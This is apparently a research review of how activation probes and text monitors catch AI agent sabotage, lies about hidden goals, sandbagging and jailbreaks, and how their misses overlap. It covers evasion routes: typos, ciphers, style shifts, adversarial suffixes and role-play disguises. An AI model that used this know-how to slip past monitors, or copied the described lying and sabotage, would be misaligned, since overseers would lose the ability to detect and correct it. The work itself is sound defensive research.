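They also report results for the EFC probe and several text monitors on exactly the same BashArena steps. The first two columns of figures below are their results at a 1% false-positive rate, and the other columns are calculated from those two. "Own model" means a copy of the agent's model that read the transcript as a text monitor. The lowest possible joint miss rate is zero in every row.

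| Agent | Text monitor | Probe misses | Monitor misses | Minimum share of the monitor's misses that the probe catches | Highest possible joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27% | 65% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Own model | 27% | 58% | 53% | 27% | 16% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% | 49% | 31% | 34% | 17% |
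| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8% | 52% | 85% | 8% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | Own model | 8% | 24% | 67% | 8% | 2% |

The rows in which the text monitor used the agent's own model best show what activations contribute. In the studies by Oldfield and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues, much of a probe's advantage seemed to come from using the agent's model, whether or not it used the original run. In these rows, the probe still caught more than half of the steps the text monitor missed.

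Labeling errors probably don't explain those misses. The researchers checked a sample of 87 BashArena steps that were originally labeled as sabotage but that the agent's own model had not flagged. Another judge, which could also read the agent's reasoning, agreed with the label for 97.7% of them.

A bigger concern is that the secret instructions presumably influenced the agent's activations, so the probe may have partly detected the instructions themselves, which the text monitors weren't given. In a real case of sabotage, there may be no such instructions. The researchers also asked the agent's model about its actions and measured how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No". This self-report had the same context as the probe, but the best probe caught more sabotage steps for all three agents, which suggests that the instructions don't fully explain the probe's results.

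### The text monitor can also add something

The results for Nemotron-3 Ultra on SHADE-Arena show why comparing at one threshold isn't enough. Each percentage is the share of sabotage steps caught.

| Allowed false-positive rate | Best of the four probes | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63.7% | 17.3% |
| 5% | 78.9% | 88.9% |

At a 2% false positive rate, out of every 100 sabotage steps, the probe must have caught at least 46 that the monitor missed. At a 5% rate, the monitor must have caught at least 10 that the probe missed, or about 47% of the probe's misses. The monitor's refusals to judge a step counted as flags, but they could account for only about 2 of those 10. This is good evidence that a text monitor can add protection to a probe, at least for a developer who can tolerate a 5% false positive rate.

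Few developers could tolerate a 1% false positive rate on every step. In the SHADE-Arena runs with Qwen3.5-397B, honest episodes averaged about 31 steps. If false positives occurred independently on 1% of steps, about 27% of honest episodes would contain at least one. For BashArena's longer episodes, the figure would be about 54%. False positives probably cluster in certain episodes, so the true shares would be lower, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may still be a problem in real use.

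A detector can miss many sabotage steps in an episode and still catch the sabotage. After the first step that a labeling model identified as sabotage, the researchers counted every later step in the episode as sabotage too. A detector that flags the payment in the Cabo example but no later step therefore gets a high miss rate, even though one flag would be enough for someone to investigate. For a safety case, it is more useful to count the episodes in which neither detector flags any sabotage step.

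The results leave out some of the hardest episodes. The researchers excluded any episode with secret instructions in which the labeling model found no sabotage step. This makes sense when the agent never attempted the sabotage, but it also removed 20 of Kimi K3's 274 successful attacks. All 20 came from a scenario about dividing money between charities, where the labeling model couldn't tell from any single step whether the agent was favoring one recipient. A text monitor might well miss this kind of sabotage, and the results don't show whether the probe would detect it.

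### When a text monitor gives no verdict

A text monitor can also fail because it refuses to judge a step or because its provider blocks the request. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no score for 3,434 of the 21,720 steps by Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic's safety filter blocked all of these requests, in most cases citing the company's rules on cyber content. It blocked requests for about half of the sabotage steps and about 5% of the harmless ones.

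The developer then has to decide how to score a refusal. When refusals counted as "not suspicious", Opus ranked sabotage steps no better than chance. When they counted as the highest suspicion score, the 4.8% of harmless steps that Opus refused became false positives, so no threshold could keep the false positive rate to 1% or 2%. Leaving out the refused steps would have tested Opus on less than half of the sabotage.

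Refusals look more useful in this test than they would in practice because about a fifth of the test steps were sabotage. If only one step in 1,000 were sabotage, and the monitor refused 55% of sabotage steps and 4.8% of harmless ones, about 99% of its refusals would be on harmless steps. A person would have to read nearly 90 refused steps, on average, to find one case of sabotage.

How often steps are refused or blocked depends on the monitor and the subject. On BashArena, between 8.2% and 16.0% of steps were refused by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or blocked by its provider, depending on the agent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure was at most 0.6%. Kimi K3 judged steps from SHADE-Arena and refused none.

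Probes can't refuse, because they only do arithmetic on activations. Adding one to a monitor that often refuses will therefore catch cases that would otherwise get no verdict. This benefit doesn't depend on activations containing any special information. An open-weight text monitor that doesn't refuse could bring much of the same benefit, and so could an agreement with the provider to turn off its filter for monitoring.

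### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The best argument that probes can catch something text classifiers can't comes from statements that are lies when one model makes them and honest when another does. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these introspective falsehoods and studied them in models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. If two models both say "I have no hidden goal" and only one of them has such a goal, a classifier that receives only this text must give both answers the same score, so it can't flag the lie without also flagging the honest answer.

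In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and the researchers removed the models' written reasoning to give the transcripts the same structure. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The models wrote their own denials, so the wording could differ slightly, but a text classifier would have no basis for linking either wording to a lie.

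The next test, run on eight models, compared each model's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The table compares the axial probe with the model's self-report, measured by how likely the model is to say that it answered truthfully. Both have a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behavior | Lies tested | Probe AUROC | Lies the probe caught | Lies the self-report caught |
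|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 255 | 1.00 | 240 | 226 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 153 | 0.94 | 77 | 54 |
| Praises work by Anthropic researchers | 306 | 0.91 | 129 | 21 |
| Invents citations | 108 | 0.91 | 40 | 30 |
| Promotes itself | 261 | 0.90 | 45 | 111 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 456 | 0.83 | 115 | 276 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 621 | 0.81 | 299 | 460 |
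| Underperforms at math in English | 282 | 0.63 | 13 | 16 |

The probe worked almost perfectly on the first model but missed about half or more of the lies told by the other seven. Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the probe missed 83% of the lies told by the self-promoting model.

The self-report needs no trained probe, and its median AUROC was about the same as the probe's. So access to the model that may be lying is what helps catch these lies, whether through its activations or by asking it a question. The two methods also worked best on different models. The probe caught at least 108 lies about Anthropic researchers that the self-report missed, and the self-report caught at least 161 lies about female users that the probe missed. A developer who already uses a probe could therefore catch more lies by also asking the model a question.

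Some lies escape certain text classifiers but not others. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions that such models often answer falsely. A text monitor built on a similar model might accept the same falsehoods. For every model except the smallest, all four probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 98%. But the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers from their text, so a text classifier with different training could also recognize the false ones. They also excluded every answer that Haiku labeled ambiguous, which made the test easier.

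### Conflicting results on hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about probes. They created 13 model versions, covering seven of the eight kinds in the table above, and tested detectors on these and on models that were simply told to lie. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

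| Detector | Balanced accuracy on instructed lies | Balanced accuracy on hidden goals | AUROC on hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy on hidden goals was close to guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary instructions. The second probe did well when the same hidden behavior came from an instruction in the prompt, so training the behavior into the model seems to have made the lies harder to detect.

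Hollinsworth and colleagues later got a median AUROC of 0.94 on the same seven behaviors, compared with 0.75 for the second probe. They estimate that between about half and all of this improvement came from using a larger probe. But the transcripts in this comparison included the models' reasoning, which often mentions the hidden goal. When they removed the reasoning and asked a follow-up question, the median was 0.90. Probes can therefore do better on these models than Cooney and colleagues found, although even with a high AUROC, most of the lies went undetected at a strict threshold.

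In tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because they kept only training examples in which the model being tested acknowledged the hidden behavior in its reasoning, to make sure that it was really lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise kept only lies that a monitor had flagged after reading the reasoning, so a probe and that monitor can never miss the same lie in their data.

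A text monitor may add to a probe mainly when it can read the model's reasoning. On instructed lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which normally answers without writing out its reasoning, the language-model judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.53 and the older probe design had 0.84. On Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning, the judge had 0.98 and the probe again had 0.84. The judge was not shown the instruction to lie in either test.

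### When a miss may not be a miss

The worst result in the table of hidden behaviors was for the model that deliberately underperforms at math. The probe caught only 13 of its 282 lies. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught 18, and the self-report caught 16. Even if no two methods caught the same lie, all three missed 235 of the 282, or 83%. All three draw on the model's internal computations or its answer probabilities, so combining them doesn't solve the problem.

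Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. If so, its denials aren't lies, and the probe should not flag them. When the researchers had the model answer a math question before asking about the goal, so that the conversation contained an example of the behavior, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers had selected only lies in which the model's reasoning mentioned the goal, so all 282 cases did. Cooney and colleagues also found that their versions of this model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions. The example might have made the model aware of its goal, or it might just have given the probe more evidence.

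Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model that promotes a fictional cloud company to steer users toward it only when a line in the prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The model recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier users.

When the researchers asked about the goal on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, the same as its false-positive rate. They suggest that the model has no such goal in that setting, so the denials may be sincere. Nothing in the text would lead a text classifier to flag them either. Whether or not this counts as a joint miss, an auditor who ran both detectors only on the free tier might learn nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers.

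Both kinds of detector may also fail on unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies produced by open-weight models. On kinds of lies absent from the training data, these detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them. Probes similarly lost accuracy when Cooney and colleagues moved from instructed lies to hidden goals. If a new kind of lie weakens both detectors at once, their joint miss rate on familiar lies will understate their joint miss rate on new ones.

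## Why some cases escape both detectors

There are good reasons to expect both detectors to miss more of the same cases than they would if their errors were independent. The most general is that some cases are harder to detect than others, which matters even if two teams build the detectors without sharing data or ideas.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy to detect and 10% are hard. Each detector misses 1% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones, and the two detectors' misses are independent within each group.

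| Cases | Share of all cases | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

The joint miss rate is seven times the 0.35% that a developer would expect from multiplying each detector's 5.9% miss rate by itself. About 85% of the cases the probe misses are hard ones, and the classifier has a 50% chance of missing each of those. Overall, the classifier misses about 43% of the cases that the probe misses.

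Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general result for NASA, which wanted to know how much reliability a system gains from running several separately written programs. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. If θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on input x, the chance that two of them both fail on a random input is

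P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. In the example, the terms are 0.35% and 2.16%. Failures are independent only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. The formula gives an average over possible pairs, so a particular pair can do better or worse.

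A probe and a text classifier come from different methods, which may find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If methods A and B have their own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If it is negative, both detectors miss the same case less often than they would if their misses were independent. The next table varies only the number of hard cases the detectors share. For each detector, 10% of cases are still hard and the overall miss rate is still 5.9%.

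| Cases that are hard for both | Joint miss rate | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 7.2 |
| 5% | 1.3% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 0.35% | 1 |
| None | 0.11% | 0.3 |

For the two detectors to miss cases independently, only a tenth of the cases that are hard for the probe can also be hard for the classifier. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming, in a real application, that cases hard for one method tend to be easier for the other (a negative covariance). They still expected two different methods to do better on average than one method used twice, provided that the methods are equally reliable. A second method that fails too often can be a worse choice than repeating the first, even if the two are very different.

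The joint miss rate also depends on who sends the cases. If attackers learn which cases are hard and send only those, 25% of them will escape both detectors. The overlap ratio will be 1, because the detectors' misses are independent within the hard group.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

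Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California also failed on all 323. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

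About half of the programming mistakes that the researchers found involved two or more versions. For example, more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. But versions with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four students wrongly assumed they could compare angles by comparing their cosines. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but only eight inputs made more than one version fail.

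Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

Detectors learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, so their overlap could be larger or smaller. But the model requires only that some cases are harder to detect than others. This is clearly true for Google's detectors, since the probe and the text classifier both did worst on the same two types of cyberattack prompt.

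### When both detectors depend on the same words

A probe may depend on the same textual clues as a text classifier. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested this for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behavior, such as those in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

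They also trained models to show two of these behaviors without ever putting them into words.

| Behavior | AUROC with textual evidence | AUROC on models that never verbalize the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.51 is about as good as guessing. If other behaviors follow this pattern, a probe and a text classifier will both catch models that write down what they are doing and miss models that don't.

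This doesn't prove that activations contain nothing beyond the text. Filtering out tokens also removes the activations computed at those tokens, which may hold more information than the words do. A model trained to sandbag may also represent its behavior differently from one told to sandbag, so a probe could fail even though the information is there. In the deception tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, some probes separated lies from honest denials with almost the same wording. But their probe did worst on the model that deliberately underperformed at math, which is a form of sandbagging.

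The result also matters for comparing detectors, because researchers normally filter out such clues when they test a text monitor. If they leave the clues in for the probe, it may seem to catch cases the monitor can't detect when it only has more text to work with. Before attributing the difference to the activations, a developer should check whether a text classifier catches the same cases when given the same text.

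Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page also notes that one of its deception probes may partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, the directions in activation space that a probe weighted most heavily appeared to represent surface features of its training data. The researchers had a language model look at examples for each direction and pick the directions that seemed to represent deception more generally. On a test about insider trading, using only these directions closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one with the best directions, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

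Relying on words is less of a problem when detecting jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the text. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* calls probes a highly reasonable tool for this, but argues that researchers need better methods to evaluate them on behavior that the output can't reveal.

### Shared training data and similar models

Both kinds of detector do worse on cases unlike their training data. The fine-tuned lie detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found a similar drop for probes that detect malicious prompts. They assembled 29 public datasets and tested five probe designs on datasets left out of training, where AUROC fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

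If a developer trains a probe and a text classifier on the same examples, attacks unlike those examples become the hard group in the model above. Training the probe on the text classifier's scores, as Anthropic did, could also make the probe repeat the classifier's mistakes on familiar attacks.

Training the two detectors on different examples may not stop them from missing the same cases, because the underlying language models also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On a second set of questions, covering 71 models, sharing a developer added only 2 points. A Google model and a model from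 the company Writer still gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions in this set that they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Another of their tests is closer to a comparison of detector scores than agreement on wrong answers, which doesn't measure shared misses. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a person's rating from each model's rating to get its error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if the person rated a résumé too low, all the models would appear to rate it too high.

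This suggests that a text classifier from a different developer will probably reduce shared misses only a little. It is less clear how much the finding applies to a probe, which uses a language model's activations but not its answers.

### Typos, style and encoded text

Some changes to a prompt affect a probe much more than a text classifier. David and colleagues found that a typo in a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B rotated the activation at the affected token by roughly 43 to 56 degrees, and that the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so a typo near the end can change the probe's score even when the meaning is obvious.

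The researchers made an average of 3.3 small edits per prompt, mostly near the end. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts that a last-token probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In a separate stress test, they put a typo in every second word. The table shows the loss in percentage points for three probe designs.

| What the probe uses | Errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
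|---|---|---|
| The last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| The average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| A small neural network, averaged over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |

The design that best tolerated errors near the end was the worst of the three when typos appeared throughout. The best remedy for the last-token probe was to add a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations there, which reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with typos left a loss of 3.7 points.

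A text classifier would probably still recognize most of these prompts. A language model that compared the original and altered versions rated the user's intent as the same in 94.6% of pairs. Many text classifiers also have their own instructions after the text they classify, which could protect them the way the added text protects the probe.

A problem that affects only the probe can make the overlap look better even as more harmful cases escape both detectors. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful cases, the probe missed 50, the classifier missed 80, and both missed 20. Suppose typos make the probe miss another 100 cases at random. The classifier will miss about six of them, so joint misses rise from 20 to about 26. But the overlap ratio falls from 5 to about 2.2, because the probe's miss rate has tripled.

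Changes of style can also make probes fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and tested them on eight changes of style. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from training, so the weakness came mostly from narrow training data. A text classifier trained on the same narrow data might have the same weakness, in which case both detectors would miss the same cases when the style changed.

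A change in the kind of deception can reverse a probe's ranking. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes trained on role-played lies had AUROCs between about 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually scored sandbagging lower than honest answers. Reversing the scores would have fixed this, but a developer would need labeled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them.

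Encoded text is more likely to defeat a text classifier. He et al. tested probes on requests written in five simple ciphers, one of which swaps each pair of neighboring letters, so "poison" becomes "opsino". Llama 3.1 couldn't read the ciphers at first, and the probes did little better than chance. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, its activations apparently represented the decoded request, because the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without retraining, compared with 99.90% on ordinary text.

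When a request is written in a cipher that a text classifier hasn't learned, the classifier sees only scrambled letters, so a probe should catch many requests that it misses. If the guarded model can't read the cipher either, both detectors may miss the request, but the model can't give a useful answer. A developer could also block text that the classifier can't read, though this would cause some false positives. The two detectors also differ on very long prompts, which defeated several of Google's probes but not its text classifier.

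### When the guarded model fails too

A probe reads the activations of the same model that answers or refuses the request. If an attack works by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, it could prevent the refusal and evade the probe at once. This overlap matters because a request the probe misses does little damage if the model refuses it.

Suppose the model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses the rest, and the probe misses 50 of the 1,000. If the probe's misses are unrelated to the model's failures to refuse, about 5 of them will be among the 100 answered requests. If the model answers every request the probe misses, all 50 will be among those 100, and the probe will miss 50% of the requests that matter instead of 5%.

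Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, found evidence that the two detectors don't miss all the same cases. They trained probes on each layer of several open-weight models. When they disguised harmful prompts, for example as role-play, refusals fell by 41%, but the middle-layer probes' performance fell by only 6%. Many disguises therefore stopped the model from refusing without removing the signal the probes used.

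In one model, probes on the early layers reliably detected harmful prompts that began by presenting the request as fiction, while probes on the final layers missed most of them. Liu and colleagues think that safety training mainly affects the later layers, where disguising a request can override its effect. If so, a probe that reads only the last layers will miss more of the prompts that the model also fails to refuse.

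The study's percentages are averages, so the prompts that the probes missed could still be mostly ones that the model answered. The training data was also narrow, with 1,000 harmful prompts describing explicit images and 1,000 harmless ones describing scenes at home. Several test collections also consisted of image prompts, so Sentinel may partly detect sexual or violent vocabulary. On a more varied collection that included tweets and harmful requests, its AUROC with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.783, compared with 0.843 for a text classifier trained to detect explicit content. Probes on the same Llama model flagged 91.1% of prompts in a jailbreak collection, which is more relevant to misuse, though their false-positive rate on similar harmless prompts would also matter.

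David and colleagues give an example in which refusal and detection may fail together. Heavy typos got a malicious request past the model's own safety training, and the same kind of typos made all three probes in the table less accurate. Though only one example, it shows why developers should test noisy prompts on both the guarded model and the detectors.

An attacker who targets the probe may cause misses that a text classifier doesn't share. Liu and colleagues gave an automated attacker full access to their detectors and had it add text to the end of harmful prompts until the detector stopped flagging them. The attacker always succeeded against a single-layer probe, after about 13 steps on average. Against Sentinel it succeeded up to 58% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that such attacks are effectively infeasible. The harmful request stays in plain words, so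 a text classifier built on another model may well still catch it.

### Sorting the misses by cause

A developer can learn which of these causes matters most by sorting harmful cases into groups and making a separate two-by-two table for each. The groups must include the cases that both detectors caught, because miss rates can't be calculated without them. The people sorting the cases shouldn't know the detectors' verdicts. Otherwise, they might create a group containing only joint misses, where each detector's miss rate would be 100% and the overlap ratio would be 1 whatever the cause.

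The table below divides the 1,000 cases from the earlier example into four invented groups. In that example, if the detectors missed cases independently, we would expect 4 joint misses, but there were 20.

| Group | Cases | Probe misses | Classifier misses | Both miss | Joint misses if independent within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks in plain text | 800 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 0.1 |
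| New types of attack | 60 | 25 | 36 | 15 | 15.0 |
| Prompts with many typos | 100 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Encoded prompts | 40 | 5 | 26 | 4 | 3.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 18.9 |

If the two detectors missed cases independently within each group, they would both miss about 19 cases, so differences in difficulty between the groups explain nearly all of the overlap. Most of the overlap comes from new types of attack. If the actual number of joint misses in a group were far above the prediction, the developer would look for another cause within that group. For encoded prompts, the difference between the actual 4 and the predicted 3.3 is too small to mean anything.

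The next step is to remove the suspected cause and run both detectors again. The developer can correct the typos, decode the cipher or rewrite the prompt in a plainer style without changing the request. If the classifier flags the decoded version of a prompt it had missed, the encoding probably caused the miss. This is stronger evidence than sorting alone, because prompts with typos may also differ from other prompts in subject or length. Both detectors will still miss some cases because the text doesn't contain enough information to judge them, and these belong in a separate group.

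Evaluators can also divide each group into requests the guarded model refused and requests it answered. If the model refused most of the requests in a group that both detectors missed, improving the detectors for that group is less urgent. If it answered most of them, the same weakness may be causing both detectors and the model's own refusal behavior to fail.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend choosing a second method that is strongest where the first is weakest, which requires knowing the miss rates in each group. In the example, correcting all 12 of the probe's misses on prompts with typos would remove only one joint miss. If the developer instead retrained the probe on the new types of attack and cut its misses there from 25 to 6, expected joint misses in that group would fall from 15 to 3.6, and the total from 20 to about 9. This assumes that misses within the group remain independent.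 The developer would need fresh examples of those attacks to confirm the improvement.

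## How to combine the two detectors, and what each method does to misses

A probe and a text classifier each give a case a score, but a service has to make one decision. A developer can flag a case if either detector fires, flag it only if both fire, average the scores, or use a cascade. All four rules trade misses against false positives, so comparing them requires data on harmless cases as well as harmful ones.

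### Flagging on either verdict, or only on both

In the worked example with 1,000 harmful cases, the probe missed 50 and the classifier missed 80, including 20 that both missed. Suppose the same detectors also score 10,000 harmless cases.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Probe clears | 80 | 9,820 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

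The two tables give the results of each rule.

| Rule | Misses in 1,000 harmful cases | False positives in 10,000 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 50 | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 80 | 100 |
| Flag if either fires | 20 | 180 |
| Flag only if both fire | 110 | 20 |

In general, if m₁ and m₂ are the separate miss rates, j is the joint miss rate, f₁ and f₂ are the separate false-positive rates, and g is the share of harmless cases that both detectors flag, then

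either fires: miss rate = j, false-positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − g

both fire: miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − j, false-positive rate = g

The either rule works best when the detectors miss different harmful cases but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. The both rule works best in the opposite situation. Without g or j, a developer can still calculate the worst case. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-positive rate of the either rule is at most f₁ + f₂, and the both rule catches at least the sum of the two catch rates minus 100%. In the example, that minimum is 95% + 92% − 100% = 87%, and the rule catches 89%.

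There are 16 rules for combining two yes-or-no verdicts, and most are useless. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, explain that if both tests do better than chance, the only efficient choices are to count a case as positive when either test is positive, to count it only when both are, or to use one test alone. They also give the example of COVID-19, where antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then a PCR test is likely to be negative. Because the antibody and PCR tests miss very different cases, counting a positive from either could find infections that one of them would miss.

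The repeated bowel-cancer test that Fanshawe and colleagues analyzed shows how the either rule can fail. The first test caught 90% of cancers and wrongly flagged 9.9% of patients without cancer. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the either rule would have caught 99% of cancers. It caught only 90%, because the second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed. False positives still rose to 13.6%. The study included only ten cancer patients, so it can't show that repeating the test never helps, but the additional false positives are certain.

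*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a small example with one monitor that reads activations and another that reads text. They monitored GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". The activation monitor used features that indicate which name the model is about to predict. The text monitor was a hand-written rule that finds the name appearing only once.

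Both monitors caught every case they were supposed to catch, so flagging a case when either monitor flagged it could not reduce misses. That rule also kept the activation monitor's false positives, which rose from about 1% on familiar sentences to 4% on reworded ones. Requiring both monitors to flag a case removed all of these false positives without adding any misses. The either-monitor rule would reduce misses in a test where the monitors missed different cases.

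Munigety then assumed that the hand-written rule would fail on 5% of real queries. Under that assumption, the "both" rule caught 94% of errors, compared with 99% for the activation monitor alone. If 2% of queries contain an error and each missed error costs $50, the additional misses cost about $50 per 1,000 queries. The activation monitor alone was cheapest, at $8.96 per 1,000 queries. Munigety also suggests that the "both" rule becomes best when misses cost far more than false positives, but the study's cost formula implies the opposite, because this rule adds misses.

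### The either rule on a fixed false-positive budget

In the worked example, the either rule cuts misses from 50 to 20 but nearly doubles the false positives. A developer who can't accept the extra false positives has to raise both thresholds, which brings back some of the misses.

As a simple model, suppose each detector's scores on harmless cases follow a normal distribution, and its scores on harmful cases follow the same distribution shifted up by 5 standard deviations. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is 1.91 standard deviations below the harmful average, so each detector misses 2.8% of harmful cases.

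If the two detectors' scores are independent within each class, the pair misses 0.08% of harmful cases, the product of the two miss rates. But flagging a case when either detector flags it means flagging 0.2% of harmless cases, twice the 0.1% limit. To get back to 0.1%, the developer can allow each detector to flag only 0.05% of harmless cases, which raises both thresholds to 3.29. Each detector then misses 4.4% of harmful cases, and the pair misses 0.19%. This is much lower than the original 2.8% for a single detector, but more than twice the 0.08% calculated before the thresholds were raised.

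When one detector is much weaker, sharing the budget can make the pair worse than the better detector alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, using requests that combine an image with a question. They compared a probe on the model's activations with another probe that read the result of a second pass through the same model under safety instructions. The second detector was therefore not a text classifier, but the arithmetic of combining the verdicts is the same.

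The thresholds were chosen on separate data to keep the whole system's false-positive rate within 5%. These results are for SmolVLM2, a small open-weight model, on new images in the VSCBench benchmark.

| Rule | Unsafe requests caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 34.9% | 2.4% |
| Second pass alone | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| Flag if either fires | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| Flag only if both fire | 4.2% | 0.0% |

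The either rule caught fewer unsafe requests than the probe alone and had more false positives. The second pass had used up part of the budget while catching little. In all four tests on new images, the either rule caught less than the better single detector. It caught more than the probe alone in one comparison in the supplement, 92.3% against 88.0%, but many images in that test appeared in both the training and the test data. Its false-positive rate was also higher, 4.3% against 2.6%.

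### Averaging the scores

The either rule and the both rule use only the verdicts, so they discard how close each score was to the threshold. Averaging the scores keeps this information. Two detectors rarely give the same harmless case a high score unless they tend to make the same mistakes, so the average can have a lower threshold, which catches cases that both detectors narrowly miss.

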